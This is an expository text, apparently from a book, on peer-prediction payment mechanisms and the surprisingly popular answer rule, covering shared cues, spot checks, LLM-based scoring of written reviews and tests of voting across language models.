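Zheng, Yu and Chen (2021), in *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction*, ask what an organiser must know for honesty to be a strict equilibrium. They mostly study payments that score each question separately, as did all the mechanisms they knew of that make honesty a strict equilibrium. For any given frequency of peers' answers, the beliefs that go with different signals must fall into different cells of a power diagram, as in the single-question case. With two possible answers, one threshold must separate these beliefs.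 In Dasgupta and Ghosh's mechanism, the threshold is the base rate.

The organiser must also be able to construct the threshold from the other answers he has. A peer's answer to one other question is enough if the threshold is proportional to the base rate, but he would need answers to two if it depended on the square of the base rate. Whatever form the payments take, he must be able to recover the labels on one person's answers if he sees the joint distribution of reports with those labels removed. He can do this for h and l if he knows that guests tend to have similar stays.

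Asking for less information does not always make elicitation easier. Zheng and colleagues consider two people whose signals are independent once the state is fixed, and an organiser who is uncertain about the joint distribution of states and signals. When there are more than two states, the organiser can elicit a person's whole probability distribution if he knows the prior probability of each state and some other conditions hold. But he cannot elicit the mean alone with payments that score each question separately.

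Even when honesty pays best on average, respondents may not notice. A single bonus-and-penalty payment in the hotel example has a mean of 0.08 and a standard deviation of 0.68. An honest guest would need about 290 independent payments for her expected average to be two standard errors above zero. Averaging the penalty over all available pairs of different hotels reduces the noise.

For people who dislike risk, the organiser can again pay in lottery tickets. If each score gives a (1 + score)/2 chance of winning the prize, an honest guest wins with probability 0.54, and one who always says h wins with probability 0.50. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* looks for guarantees that cover everyone who prefers more money to less, and focuses on agreement payments because their individual scores take only a few values.

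A more basic requirement is that the questions look alike before people answer them. Suppose Anna reviews a famous hotel that everyone thinks has a 0.95 chance of being good, compared with the usual 0.8 for other hotels. After a poor stay, she thinks a peer has a 0.722 chance of saying h. Since the usual share of h elsewhere is 0.70, she does better by reporting h anyway. *Peer Prediction with Heterogeneous Tasks* (2016) identifies the same weakness on map platforms, where users review very different places in a city.

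Known relations between questions can sometimes replace the requirement that the questions be similar. *Carrot and Stick* (2024) adapts the bonus and penalty to comparisons, with each person judging only one pair of items. It assumes that if A is better than B, people will prefer A to a third item at least as often as they prefer B to it. Someone who judges A better than B therefore has reason to expect different answers from a person comparing A with the third item and a person comparing B with it. Honest reporting is a strict equilibrium, and it pays more than any other equilibrium in which everyone follows the same rule, except those that only relabel the answers.

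Most of the proofs also assume that each person applies the same rule to every question. If the hotels are numbered, guests can agree to report h for odd numbers and l for even ones. Their reports then match whenever they are given the same hotel, but only about half the time for different hotels. They earn about 0.5 without visiting any hotel, six times the payment for honesty. Shnayder and colleagues prevent this by giving each person the questions in a different random order, which makes any mixture of rules equivalent to its average. Shuffling hides the numbers, but guests can still see the hotels' names and could base a rule on those.

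## Agreement on shared cues instead of the truth

Hotel guests who report by odd and even numbers must agree on that rule in advance, but students who grade each other's essays may not need to arrange anything in advance, because they can all see how long an essay is. Length is a *shared cue*, something other than the truth that several respondents can observe and agree on. A payment that compares reports also rewards agreement about the cue, and students may agree more reliably about length than about the quality of an argument.

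Suppose half the essays in a course are good, and a student who reads one carefully judges it correctly with probability 0.8. Half the essays have more than 500 words, and length is unrelated to quality. The organiser uses Dasgupta and Ghosh's bonus and penalty. Two careful readers match on the same essay with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68 and on different essays with probability 0.5, so each earns 0.18 on average. If all students instead grade long essays high and short ones low, they always match on the same essay and each earns 0.50 on average.

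The gap is even wider under the mechanisms that make honesty a dominant strategy. The last row shows the squared determinant, which is proportional to the determinant mechanism's average payment.

| | Everyone reads | Everyone counts words |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus and penalty | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| Mutual information | 0.066 | 0.693 |
| Squared determinant | 0.0081 | 0.0625 |

This does not contradict the proofs. Kong and Schoenebeck's guarantee holds because processing a signal never adds information, so reporting any given signal honestly pays best. But students can choose which signal to report. If everyone else grades by word count, a student who reads the essays earns 0, because her grades are unrelated to theirs. Multiplying all the payments does not help, since the word counters' pay rises by the same factor.

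A cue related to quality also weakens the honest equilibrium. Suppose 70% of good essays and 30% of bad ones are long. A student who counts words while everyone else reads now matches them with probability 0.62 and earns 0.12. Careful reading earns her only 0.06 more, so the organiser must multiply the payments by about 17, instead of 6, to cover $1 of effort.

### When the cue pays best

*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) proves that this problem is general. In its model, each student can make an effort to observe an informative signal about an essay, or observe another signal without effort. In the simplest case, the effortless signal is the same for all students and unrelated to the essay's quality. The proof concerns *universal* mechanisms, which work for any group of three or more and do not require the organiser to know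 how the signals are distributed.

One question is whether such a mechanism can make the honest equilibrium *Pareto dominant*, meaning that every student does at least as well in it as in any other equilibrium. Of any two signals that the mechanism can elicit honestly, one earns students at least as high a reward as the other. In some course, that signal could be a cue that takes little effort to observe, and the other could be the careful judgement. The organiser cannot tell from the reports which signal the students used, and so cannot ensure that the careful judgement earns more.

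The result is stronger when reading takes effort. Even if the two signals have the same distribution, and so earn students the same payment, students who report the cue avoid the effort of reading. For every universal mechanism, there is therefore a setting in which all students prefer reporting the cue to reporting honestly.

The theorem shows that such settings exist, but not how common they are. If careful readers agree closely and the cues are noisy, honest reporting can still earn the most. The theorem also does not cover mechanisms in which the organiser knows the prior. In the essay example, an organiser who knew the prior would expect careful readers to match on 68% of essays, and would be suspicious if they matched on all of them.

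The theorem also does not cover the original Bayesian truth serum, because that mechanism needs an infinite population. It gives an average information score of zero for reporting a cue that everyone perceives identically, as it does when all answers are the same. But if each student perceives the cue correctly with probability 0.9, reporting the cue scores 0.146 on average, more than the 0.126 for careful reading.

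### Checking a small share of the answers

A course usually has teaching assistants who can grade some of the essays. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown compare two ways of using their grades. In both, an assistant grades each essay with probability p, and the organiser pays the student grader for agreeing with the assistant. For the other essays, the organiser either uses peer prediction or pays a constant.

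Suppose length is again unrelated to quality, assistants judge correctly with probability 0.9, reading costs a student $1, and the organiser pays $50 times the bonus-and-penalty score. On a checked essay, a careful reader expects 50 × (0.74 − 0.50) = $12 and a word counter expects nothing. If the assistants check a fraction p of essays and pay for unchecked essays is constant, a student gains by reading when 12p is more than 1, so the assistants need to check only about 8% of essays. The student then does best by being honest, whatever the other students do.

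If the organiser uses peer prediction for the unchecked essays, on the same scale, careful readers expect $9 for each of them and word counters expect $25. For honesty to pay at least as well as counting words, he needs

12p + 9(1 − p) − 1 ≥ 25(1 − p),

which means checking about 61% of essays. Smaller peer payments would reduce this share, but it falls to 8% only when they disappear.

Gao and colleagues prove that adding peer prediction never reduces the number of checks needed to make honesty Pareto dominant, provided that reporting the cue would be an equilibrium that Pareto dominates honesty if reading took no effort and there were no checks. They show that all the universal mechanisms they knew of meet this condition when the cue is spread evenly over the possible answers. Students can create such a cue by *hashing* the essay's title, which means putting it through a fixed calculation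 that produces a seemingly random number. The result holds because peer prediction rewards students for doing what the group does. If the group reports the cue, the checks have to outweigh that reward, whereas with constant pay the checks only have to outweigh the effort of reading.

This comparison sets a high standard for peer prediction, because it requires honesty to be the equilibrium that pays the most. If students already expect one another to read the essays, peer payments reward careful work even without checks. Gao and colleagues also count only the checks and not the total payments, which makes sense for course marks or virtual points but less so for cash. They assume that checks are random, and leave open whether the organiser could do better by using the grades to choose which essays to check.

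Checks work less well when the cue is a good guide to quality. If 70% of good essays and 30% of bad ones are long, word counters earn $8 on a checked essay, so the teaching assistants must check 25% of essays instead of 8%. A more basic limit is that some answers can't be checked, such as whether a patient felt pain. Where checks are possible, the result supports Lehmann's advice to compare reports with the truth directly.

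### Paying for what the cue leaves out

An organiser who knows which cue the students might use can remove its value. Suppose he calculates the penalty by comparing long essays only with long ones and short essays only with short ones. Word counters now match on different essays as often as on the same one, so they earn 0. Careful readers still match less often on different essays than on the same one, and they earn 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 × (0.8 − 0.2)² = 0.15 on average when length is related to quality as above. A student in an honest group who counts words now loses 0.15, rather than 0.06.

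This is called *conditioning* on the cue, and the mechanism then pays only for information beyond what the cue provides. *Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2018) extends it to several layers of information, ordered by how much effort they take. Kong and Schoenebeck assume that people with more expertise know what people with less expertise believe. For example, when asked which US state is closest to Africa, most people guess Florida, but the answer is Maine. The common mistake is the shared cue in this case. Someone who knows the answer can also predict that others will say Florida, and under most earlier mechanisms she might say Florida herself.

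Their main example has three layers: an essay's length, its writing and its quality. All graders perceive length perfectly. They judge writing correctly 90% of the time and quality 70% of the time. Good writing usually goes with good quality. The table shows the mutual information between one grader's signals and those of a peer who has observed all three layers.

| What the grader observes | All the peer's signals | Peer's quality signal, given the peer's length and writing signals |
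|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.6931 | 0 |
| Length and writing | 0.9190 | 0.0041 |
| Length, writing and quality | 0.9305 | 0.0115 |

If the organiser pays equally for all shared information, a grader who only looks at the writing earns almost 99% of what a careful reader earns. Kong and Schoenebeck instead pay for each layer of information separately, after conditioning on the layers that take less effort to assess, and give the deeper layers more weight. For the quality layer alone, the careful reader earns 2.8 times as much as the grader who only looks at the writing.

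They also calculate the cheapest weights for a group of ten graders. Two can judge quality at an effort cost of 5, and the other eight at a cost of 10. The solution gives length almost no weight, writing a weight of 0.556 and quality a weight of about 424. The two efficient graders then earn just enough to cover their effort, and the other eight would earn too little to justify careful reading. The organiser needs at least two careful readers because one would have no peer to compare with. A weight of 424 on such a small quantity would magnify any error in estimating it, so the payments could be very noisy.

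Kong and Schoenebeck prove that, with suitable weights and under their assumptions, each person does best to choose the effort that is worthwhile for her and report everything she has learned, if she expects the others to do the same. They did not test this on people. They suggest giving some graders only 15 seconds per essay and paying the others for information that remains after conditioning on those quick grades. They also mention stereotypes, such as those based on race or sex, as easily obtained signals that an organiser might want to condition on.

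### Scoring written reviews

These mechanisms compare answers chosen from a short list. *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) extends peer prediction to written reviews. The method gives a language model one review of a paper and scores that reviewer by the logarithm of the probability the model then assigns to the text of another review of the same paper. The model's forecast replaces the prior that the organiser had to know in Miller and colleagues' mechanism.

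Two reviews can resemble each other because they summarise the same paper or because the reviewers write in the same style. Lu and colleagues therefore first had a language model rewrite the reviews in a standard form. In a second version of the method, they also gave the scoring model the paper's abstract. A review that only repeats the abstract should get a low score, because the model can already use the abstract to predict the other review.

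They tested both versions on 911 reviews of 300 papers submitted to ICLR 2020, a machine-learning conference. They chose that year because few reviewers were using language models then. In 500 trials for each comparison, they replaced a human review with one written by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 and measured how far the score fell.

| Scoring model sees the abstract | Replacement written by | Average fall in score | Standard deviation |
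|---|---|---|---|
| No | GPT-3.5 | 10.0 | 19.3 |
| No | GPT-4 | 2.9 | 20.5 |
| Yes | GPT-3.5 | 9.2 | 14.2 |
| Yes | GPT-4 | 5.4 | 14.7 |

The scores with and without the abstract are on different scales, so the drops are easier to compare in standard deviations. For GPT-4, the drop was 0.14 standard deviations without the abstract and 0.36 when the scoring model was given it. If the differences are roughly normal, as Lu and colleagues report, the human review scored higher in about 56% of pairs without the abstract and 64% with it. This is a clear improvement on average, but the score is still a poor way to judge a single review.

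Lu and colleagues used the generated reviews as examples of low effort, assuming that human reviews were better. Both GPT models are now old, so the results are weak evidence of how current models compare with human reviewers. The study scored existing texts and paid no one, so it does not show how reviewers would respond to the incentive.

In *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard*, Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2024) adapted the method to evaluate language models. Their score is the increase in the log probability that a scoring model assigns to a human review when it is also given the review under evaluation. They first compared the scores with an instructor's grades for about 180 student reviews. The rank correlation was 0.30 for the original texts, 0.43 after standardising the style and 0.48 after also conditioning on an abstract. Simply asking GPT-4o to grade the reviews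 gave a slightly higher correlation of 0.54.

But GPT-4o's grades were easier to manipulate. When Xu and colleagues replaced human reviews with ones invented from the abstracts alone, GPT-4o's grades rose by 0.72 standard deviations. Their own score fell by 0.19, or by 0.57 when conditioned on the abstract. Adding meaningless sentences also raised GPT-4o's grades slightly but did not raise their scores.

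Xu and colleagues then had several models review 300 papers from ICLR 2023. Some of the large models scored higher than the average human reviewer, even after the researchers conditioned on the abstract. When they also conditioned on the strengths and weaknesses that the papers' authors had stated, human reviewers scored highest. Xu and colleagues suggest that the models repeated the authors' statements, while human reviewers often left them out to save effort. The ranking therefore depended on which cues the researchers removed, and removing another might change it again. Removing too much is also a risk, since a reviewer may be right to repeat a serious weakness that the authors admit.

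The method also needs original human reviews for comparison. Xu and colleagues warn that if GPT-4o wrote all of the comparison reviews, it might unfairly receive the highest score. Its habits and errors would then be a shared cue.

### Cues that nobody has named

Later work has the same weakness. *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* (Jiang, Feng and Mehta, 2025) uses a bonus and penalty to decide which web pages a language model should summarise. The method breaks the pages' content into separate claims, which take the place of the questions. It judges each page only on claims taken from the other pages, so that a page cannot influence the claims used to judge it. In the paper's experiments, the method made the summaries more accurate. However, the proofs assume that different pages' statements about a claim are independent, given whether the claim is true. Pages that copy the same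 advertisement break this assumption, and can earn high scores for repeating its false claims.

An organiser can condition only on cues that he has thought of. Kong and Schoenebeck acknowledge that graders might agree on an apparently irrelevant cue, such as the third letter of an essay's third word. Suppose the organiser compares only essays of similar length, and the students give a high grade whenever that letter is in a chosen half of the alphabet. If this splits the essays evenly, the students again earn 0.50, compared with 0.15 for careful readers. A teaching assistant's checks would make this rule unprofitable even if the organiser had not thought of it, because the letter does not help students predict the assistant's grade.

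## The surprisingly popular answer

A shared cue can also mislead people who have no reason to lie. The capital of Pennsylvania is Harrisburg, but most people say Philadelphia, perhaps because they remember only that it is a large, historic city. Paying them to be honest would not correct this mistake, because they are already saying what they believe.

The mechanisms so far pay people to answer honestly, but an organiser who already has honest answers still has to choose between them when people disagree. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) propose choosing the *surprisingly popular* answer, the one whose share of votes exceeds the share that respondents predicted for it. Each person gives an answer and a forecast, as in the Bayesian truth serum. The serum's information score pays for the same kind of surprise, but here the organiser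 uses it to select an answer and doesn't have to pay anyone.

### The Philadelphia question

Suppose 90% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and 65% would say yes if it were not. Everyone knows these percentages and initially considers the two possibilities equally likely. A person's inclination to say yes or no is her signal.

Someone who says yes puts the probability that Philadelphia is the capital at 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.65) = 0.58. She therefore predicts that

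0.58 × 90% + 0.42 × 65% = 80%

of people will say yes. Someone who says no puts the probability at 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.35) = 0.22 and predicts 71%. Since Philadelphia is not the capital, 65% of respondents say yes, and the average prediction is

0.65 × 80% + 0.35 × 71% = 76%.

The actual share of 65% is below the predicted 76%, so "yes" is less popular than people predicted. "No" has 35% of the votes against a prediction of 24%, which makes it the surprisingly popular answer.

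The rule works because the votes come from the actual world, while the predictions are averages over both worlds. No voter is sure which world is the actual one, so everyone gives some weight to the one in which 90% say yes. This raises every prediction above 65%. If Philadelphia were the capital, the same uncertainty would keep every prediction below 90%, and "yes" would be the surprisingly popular answer.

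Prelec and colleagues prove that this holds for any question with two possible answers if the crowd is very large, the respondents are ideal Bayesians with a common prior and independent signals, and not everyone votes for the correct answer. People who vote for an answer think it more likely to be correct than people who vote against it do. By Bayes' rule, the answer must then get a larger share of the votes in the world where it is correct than in the world where it is not. Each respondent predicts a weighted average of these two shares, so nobody predicts more votes for the correct answer than it gets, and only someone certain of it predicts as many.

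The theorem does not cover unanimous votes, and the wording of the question can produce one. In the hotel example, guests who had a poor stay still put the probability that the hotel is well run at 0.53. If the organiser asks whether the hotel is well run, every guest says yes and predicts that everyone else will too, so no answer is more popular than predicted. Asking guests whether their own stay was good avoids this problem. At a badly run hotel, 30% report a good stay, well below the average prediction of 62%, which reveals that the hotel is badly run. *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* (2021) states the rule in this form, with each person reporting her signal rather than her conclusion.

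### Why votes and confidence are not enough

An organiser could instead ask people how confident they are and give more weight to confident votes. In the Philadelphia example, those who say no are more confident than those who say yes (0.78 compared with 0.58), but there are too few of them to change the result, and "yes" still wins. Choosing the answer whose supporters are more confident would work here, but another question can produce exactly the same votes and confidence when the opposite answer is right.

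Prelec and colleagues use the question whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which it is. With invented numbers to match the first example:

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability that "yes" is correct | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Share saying yes if "yes" is correct | 90% | 65% |
| Share saying yes if "no" is correct | 65% | 28% |
| **Actual share saying yes** | 65% | 65% |
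| **Confidence of those who say yes** | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| **Confidence of those who say no** | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Average predicted share saying yes | 76% | 45% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | no | yes |

The rows in bold show everything an organiser can learn from votes and confidence, and they are identical for the two cities. No method that uses only these can be right about both. For any set of votes and beliefs, and any number of possible answers, Prelec and colleagues show how to construct a second question that matches the first in this way but has a different correct answer. The predictions distinguish the two questions because they depend on how people would have voted if the other answer had been correct.

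### More than two answers

When there are more than two possible answers, several can be more popular than predicted, and the one with the biggest surprise may be wrong. Suppose people give answers A, B and C prior probabilities of 0.15, 0.15 and 0.70. The votes for A, B and C would divide 30–50–20 if A were correct, 15–55–30 if B were, and 5–5–90 if C were. If A is in fact correct:

| Answer | Actual share | Average predicted share | Difference | Share expected before anyone had a signal | Actual share divided by expected share |
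|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 16% | +14 | 10% | 2.9 |
| B | 50% | 35% | +15 | 19% | 2.6 |
| C | 20% | 49% | −29 | 71% | 0.3 |

B gets the most votes and also has the largest difference. B's supporters do well because they too have evidence against C, which most people expected to be the answer.

The solution of Prelec and colleagues is the last column, which they call the *prediction-normalised* vote. The organiser does not observe the shares that people would have expected in advance, but he can calculate them from the predictions. Write P(i | k) for the average share that people who voted for k predict for i. The prediction-normalised vote for k is

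actual share of k × Σ P(i | k) / P(k | i),

with the sum running over all answers i. By Bayes' rule, the sum equals 1 divided by the share that people would have expected for k in advance.

The result is proportional to the probability that k's supporters give to the true answer. A's supporters give A a probability of 0.44, B's supporters give it 0.39, and C's supporters give it 0.04. The organiser can therefore pick the answer whose supporters would be least surprised by the truth, without knowing the truth himself. This gives the correct answer if each answer's supporters think that answer more likely than other voters do. It also needs much more data, because he must estimate a separate set of predictions for each group of voters.

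Rankings make this worse, because ten items have more than 3.6 million possible orders and nobody can predict what share of people would choose each one. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) therefore proposes a way to combine votes and predictions that each cover only part of the ranking.

### Tests on people

Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 items in seven surveys:

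| Subject | Respondents | Items in each survey |
|---|---|---|
| State capitals (three surveys) | 51 business students at MIT, 32 students at Princeton, 33 members of the MIT community | 50 |
| Trivia | 39 workers on Mechanical Turk | 80 |
| Whether a skin lesion is benign or malignant | 25 dermatologists | 80 |
| Whether an artwork costs more than $30,000 (two surveys) | 20 MIT graduate students, 20 art professionals | 90 |

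Across all the items, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than majority vote. In the surveys that also measured confidence, it made 35.8% fewer errors than majority vote and 24.2% fewer than a vote weighted by confidence. It also made 22.2% fewer than choosing the answer whose supporters were most confident, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

The improvement varied by subject. Errors fell by 48% on state capitals but only 14% on trivia. The state capital questions suited the rule unusually well because every statement named the state's largest city as its capital, a tempting mistake that informed people can foresee. The researchers had chosen the trivia questions so that the majority in a pilot survey was wrong on about half of them, which left plenty of errors to correct. But respondents' average predictions were between 40% and 60% for 81% of the trivia questions, compared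 with 22% of the items in the other surveys. When people predict an even split, the surprisingly popular answer is the same as the majority's answer.

The art survey shows most clearly how the rule corrects a majority vote, which counts shared knowledge once for every voter. Everyone knows that expensive works are rare, so someone who sees an unfamiliar painting sensibly guesses that it is cheap. When shown a $100,000 work, the average professional had a 30% chance of calling it expensive, but a majority of the professionals did so only 10% of the time. Respondents expected few votes for "expensive", so about 25% of the votes was enough for the surprisingly popular rule to select that answer.

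The theory also requires people to treat their own answer as evidence of how others will answer, and they did. In the state capital surveys, respondents who thought a statement true predicted that 73% would agree, while those who thought it false predicted that 49% would call it true. The gap was wider among the dermatologists, where those who judged a lesion malignant expected 79% of their colleagues to agree, and those who judged it benign expected 34% to call it malignant.

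The advantage over majority vote can be hard to detect in a single study. Prelec and colleagues simulated ideal respondents who were individually right 75% of the time and whose majority was right 86% of the time. The surprisingly popular answer was almost always right in large crowds. But only about 40% of simulated studies with 50 questions and 30 respondents showed a statistically significant advantage.

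Later studies applied the rule to future events. Lee, Danileiko and Vi (2018) used it to predict the winners of American football games. Rutchick and co-authors (2020) tried it on football, basketball and the 2018 US midterm elections, and found it slightly better than other methods when the forecasters had demonstrated expertise. A modest gain is plausible because a football fan may know more than others about a team but cannot know the result of a game in advance, as someone can know the capital of Pennsylvania.

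### When predictions go wrong

The rule works only if the average prediction is on the correct side of the actual vote. Suppose the average prediction in the Philadelphia example were 60% instead of 76%. The actual "yes" share of 65% would then be higher than predicted, so the rule would wrongly choose "yes".

Predictions could easily drift this far. Some respondents find the second question difficult and answer 50%. If 43% of respondents do so, the average falls below 65% and the rule no longer corrects the majority. In the trivia survey, 56% of individual predictions were within ten points of an even split. Prelec and colleagues reply that such predictions only move the result towards the majority's answer, so the rule does no worse than an ordinary vote. This is true when errors move predictions towards 50%, but people can also expect too much agreement. If respondents to the Columbia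 question predicted that 70% would say yes, the rule would overturn a correct majority.

Some mistakes in predicting the vote do no harm. For example, people may predict it only for the world they think more likely. Those who say yes to Philadelphia would then predict 90% yes votes and those who say no would predict 65%, for an average of 81%, and the rule would still give "no" as the answer.

A more serious problem arises when nobody is informed. Suppose 65% of people would say yes whether or not Philadelphia were the capital. Ideal respondents would all predict 65%, and neither answer would be more popular than predicted. In a real survey of 100 people, chance alone would typically shift the actual share by about five points, and errors in the predictions would add to this. The rule would nearly always pick an answer, but it would do no better than a coin toss. The rule also can't help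 when all the available evidence points to the wrong answer. Prelec and colleagues recommend asking what is more likely "given current evidence", so that the question is one a crowd can answer.

Respondents who care about the result can also manipulate the rule. A supporter of "yes" can make that answer look surprisingly popular by predicting that nobody will choose it. With 100 respondents, 15 people who vote yes and predict 0% instead of 80% are enough to reverse the Philadelphia result. Prelec and colleagues suggest discouraging this by paying respondents according to the Bayesian truth serum, but the payments would have to outweigh what the manipulators stand to gain.

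### Other ways to use people's predictions

In several later methods, respondents give more than a vote. Wilkening, Martinie and Howe (2021) compare the average probability that people give to an answer with the average probability they expect others to give it. In the Philadelphia example, respondents give "yes" an average probability of 0.46 but expect the average to be 0.50, so this method also chooses "no". Chen, Mueller-Frank and Pai (2026), in *The Wisdom of the Crowd and Higher-Order Beliefs*, explain that the method gives more weight to people with more informative signals, which helps when the organiser knows people's probabilities as well as their votes.

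Palley and Soll (2019) apply a similar idea, which they call pivoting, to numerical estimates. Suppose everyone has read that a town has 10,000 inhabitants, but people's private impressions average 20,000. If they give the two sources equal weight, their estimates average 15,000. Each person knows that the others have read the same figure, and uses her own estimate as the best guide to their private impressions, so the average prediction of other people's estimates is 12,500. The average estimate is 2,500 higher than the average prediction, which suggests that the shared figure is too low. An organiser can therefore raise the average estimate by the same 2,500, to 17,500. This is closer to the private average of 20,000, but still cautious, because the organiser does not know how much weight people gave to the shared figure.

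Chen and colleagues go further and recover the whole pattern of votes that the organiser did not know. Suppose one person who says yes to Philadelphia and one who says no also report their probabilities, 0.581 and 0.222. Write a for the share who would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and b for the share if it were not. Their predictions of the vote give two equations:

0.581a + 0.419b = 0.795

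0.222a + 0.778b = 0.706

The solution is a = 0.90 and b = 0.65. The actual share is 65%, equal to b, so Philadelphia is not the capital. With more than two possible answers, the method uses everyone's probabilities instead of votes, and needs predictions from at least as many people as there are answers. Chen and colleagues prove that it finds the truth in a large population even if individuals' beliefs are wrong, provided the errors are not too large overall. The proof also requires most people's information to be nearly independent once the truth is fixed. They acknowledge that this is a poor assumption for people who follow the same few news sources.

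Chen and colleagues tested the method on 199 participants at the National University of Singapore, who estimated the prices of 20 digital artworks known as NFTs, using four price ranges. The method's choice was wrong by 1.25 ranges on average, compared with 1.50 for the range that participants thought most likely. For a comparison with the surprisingly popular rule, they merged the ranges into "low" and "high". Their method was right about 12 of the 20 items and the surprisingly popular rule about 10, which is what guessing would achieve. The difference was not statistically significant, and their method classified all four of the most expensive items as "low", while the surprisingly popular rule got three of them right. With so few items, the experiment is weak evidence for either method.

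### When the voters are machines

In *Machine Truth Serum*, Luo and Liu (2019) adapted the rule to classifiers, programs that sort data into categories, by treating each classifier's output as a vote. A classifier doesn't predict what other classifiers will output, so they trained an additional program for each one to predict how many of the others would agree with it on each item. A second version drops these predictions and trains a program to recognise items on which the majority is wrong, which requires examples with known answers. Both versions beat majority voting in tests on twelve datasets. The first version depends on the additional programs making mistakes of a useful kind, because if they predicted agreement perfectly, no answer would be surprisingly popular.

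In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026) combine answers from language models, using observed frequencies in place of the predicted votes. They measure, over many questions, how often one model gives an answer when another model gives it. They first shuffle the answer labels so that each is equally likely to be correct. In this setting, they prove that the correct answer's expected lead is at least as large under majority voting as under the surprisingly popular rule.

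A simple case shows why. Suppose there are two answers and all models are equally accurate, and let q be the probability that two models agree. If a share v of the models votes for an answer, its surprise is

v − [vq + (1 − v)(1 − q)] = (1 − q)(2v − 1),

which is positive exactly when v is more than half. The two rules therefore always choose the same answer. The rule can overturn a majority only if people know which answer is tempting, as they do with Philadelphia, and frequencies averaged over shuffled labels do not contain that information.

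Ai and colleagues did better with other uses of the same frequencies. If the models' errors are independent and the organiser knows how accurate each model is, the best method is a weighted vote. With two answers, a model that is right with probability x gets the weight ln [x / (1 − x)], so one model with 90% accuracy outweighs five with 60%. Ai and colleagues estimate the accuracies from how often the models agree, so they don't need an answer key. They report consistent gains over majority voting on two standard benchmarks and a set of maternal health data.

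Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, tested the original rule by asking language models for both an answer and a prediction. They used five open models from the Gemma, GPT-oss and Qwen families and took 25 samples of each answer. The models also predicted what percentage of language models would say yes. The questions came from four sets:

- 100 factual questions from BoolQ;
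- 100 questions from Com2Sense about whether a scenario makes sense;
- 100 forecasting questions about events after the models' training;
- 35 yes-or-no questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult expert questions.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the largest model, Qwen3-235B.

| Questions | Average single answer | Majority of samples | Surprisingly popular |
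|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 69.9 | 69.9 | 72.1 |
| Com2Sense | 75.6 | 77.1 | 75.3 |
| Forecasts | 51.8 | 52.1 | 52.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 21.4 | 20.2 | 25.4 |

All these differences are small compared with the uncertainty from so few questions. Pooling all five models did not consistently help either, and none of the five voting rules in the study was reliably better than a single answer. On the forecasts, every method did about as well as guessing.

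When Denisov-Blanch and colleagues pooled the models' answers to Humanity's Last Exam, the *less* surprisingly popular answer was right 80% of the time. They conclude that surprising popularity is a sign of a right answer on some questions and a wrong answer on others, so it cannot be used to check answers. However, the exam's compilers had kept only questions that leading models answered badly, which favours any rule that reverses the models' answers. On the other sets of questions, choosing the less surprisingly popular answer did no better than guessing.

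The study also found that models predicted one another's answers much better than they judged their own accuracy. Their predictions of the vote closely followed the actual vote, while their stated confidence was only weakly related to accuracy. The rule needs a minority that answers correctly and predicts that the majority will be wrong. When models share a mistake and accurately predict that they will share it, the rule has no surprisingly popular answer to select. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues suggest using predicted agreement as a warning that a question needs outside evidence.

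The researchers also gave models 10,000 random strings of characters and asked them to choose A, B, C or D. There was no correct answer, yet different models' choices had correlations as high as 0.35. The models therefore share habits as well as knowledge, and these act as a shared cue. Drawing more varied samples from one model does not remove the habits. When the researchers made the sampling more random, the most common answer changed in only 2.9% of cases. All five models date from 2025 or earlier, so stronger ones might behave differently, but the results give no reason to expect more samples from the same models to help.

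Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, reports much better results from plain voting across different models. One model produces 12 solutions to a problem. Four models from different developers then solve it independently, and their most common answer determines which solution is selected. On 30 problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, this method was right 56.7% of the time, compared with 36.7% for a majority vote among the first model's own solutions. On 674 olympiad problems, it was right 72.6% of the time, compared with 65.4%. The gain on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, was only 2.6 points and could be due to chance. Some of the improvement may come from better models on the panel, though Liu also reports an advantage when the models are equally accurate.

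The form of the questions explains much of the disagreement between the two studies. Suppose five models are each right 40% of the time and their errors are independent. On a mathematics problem with thousands of possible wrong answers, two wrong models will rarely agree, so the correct answer wins whenever at least two models find it, which happens 66% of the time. On a yes-or-no question, all the wrong models give the same answer, so the majority is right only 32% of the time.

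Models sometimes make the same mistake, even in mathematics, and voting cannot reveal it. Liu found that the whole panel agreed on one wrong answer on none of the AIME problems, 3% of the GPQA questions and 14% of those in MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Asking the models to predict one another's votes would not expose these errors, because an answer with 100% of the vote can never be less popular than predicted.

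## What happened when people were paid by these rules

In the Trick or Treat experiment, the researchers could see who was lying because they had decided which candy each player got. A surveyor who asks about opinions or private conduct has no such record, so it is hard to tell whether the Bayesian truth serum makes people more honest. Researchers have mostly relied on three checks:

- *Made-up items.* People say which names or terms they recognise, and some of these do not exist. Anyone who claims to recognise one is lying or mistaken.
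- *Private chance events.* People flip a coin or roll a die in private and earn more for some results. Nobody can check a single report, but honest reports from a large group would come close to the known odds.
- *Embarrassing admissions.* If people tend to hide some conduct, a method that produces more admissions is probably getting more honest answers.

The check on admissions is the weakest, because the researchers have to assume that they know which way people lie.

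### Names that do not exist

Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, asked people whether they recognised items such as brands, historical figures and scientific terms. The respondents did not know that a third of the items were made up.

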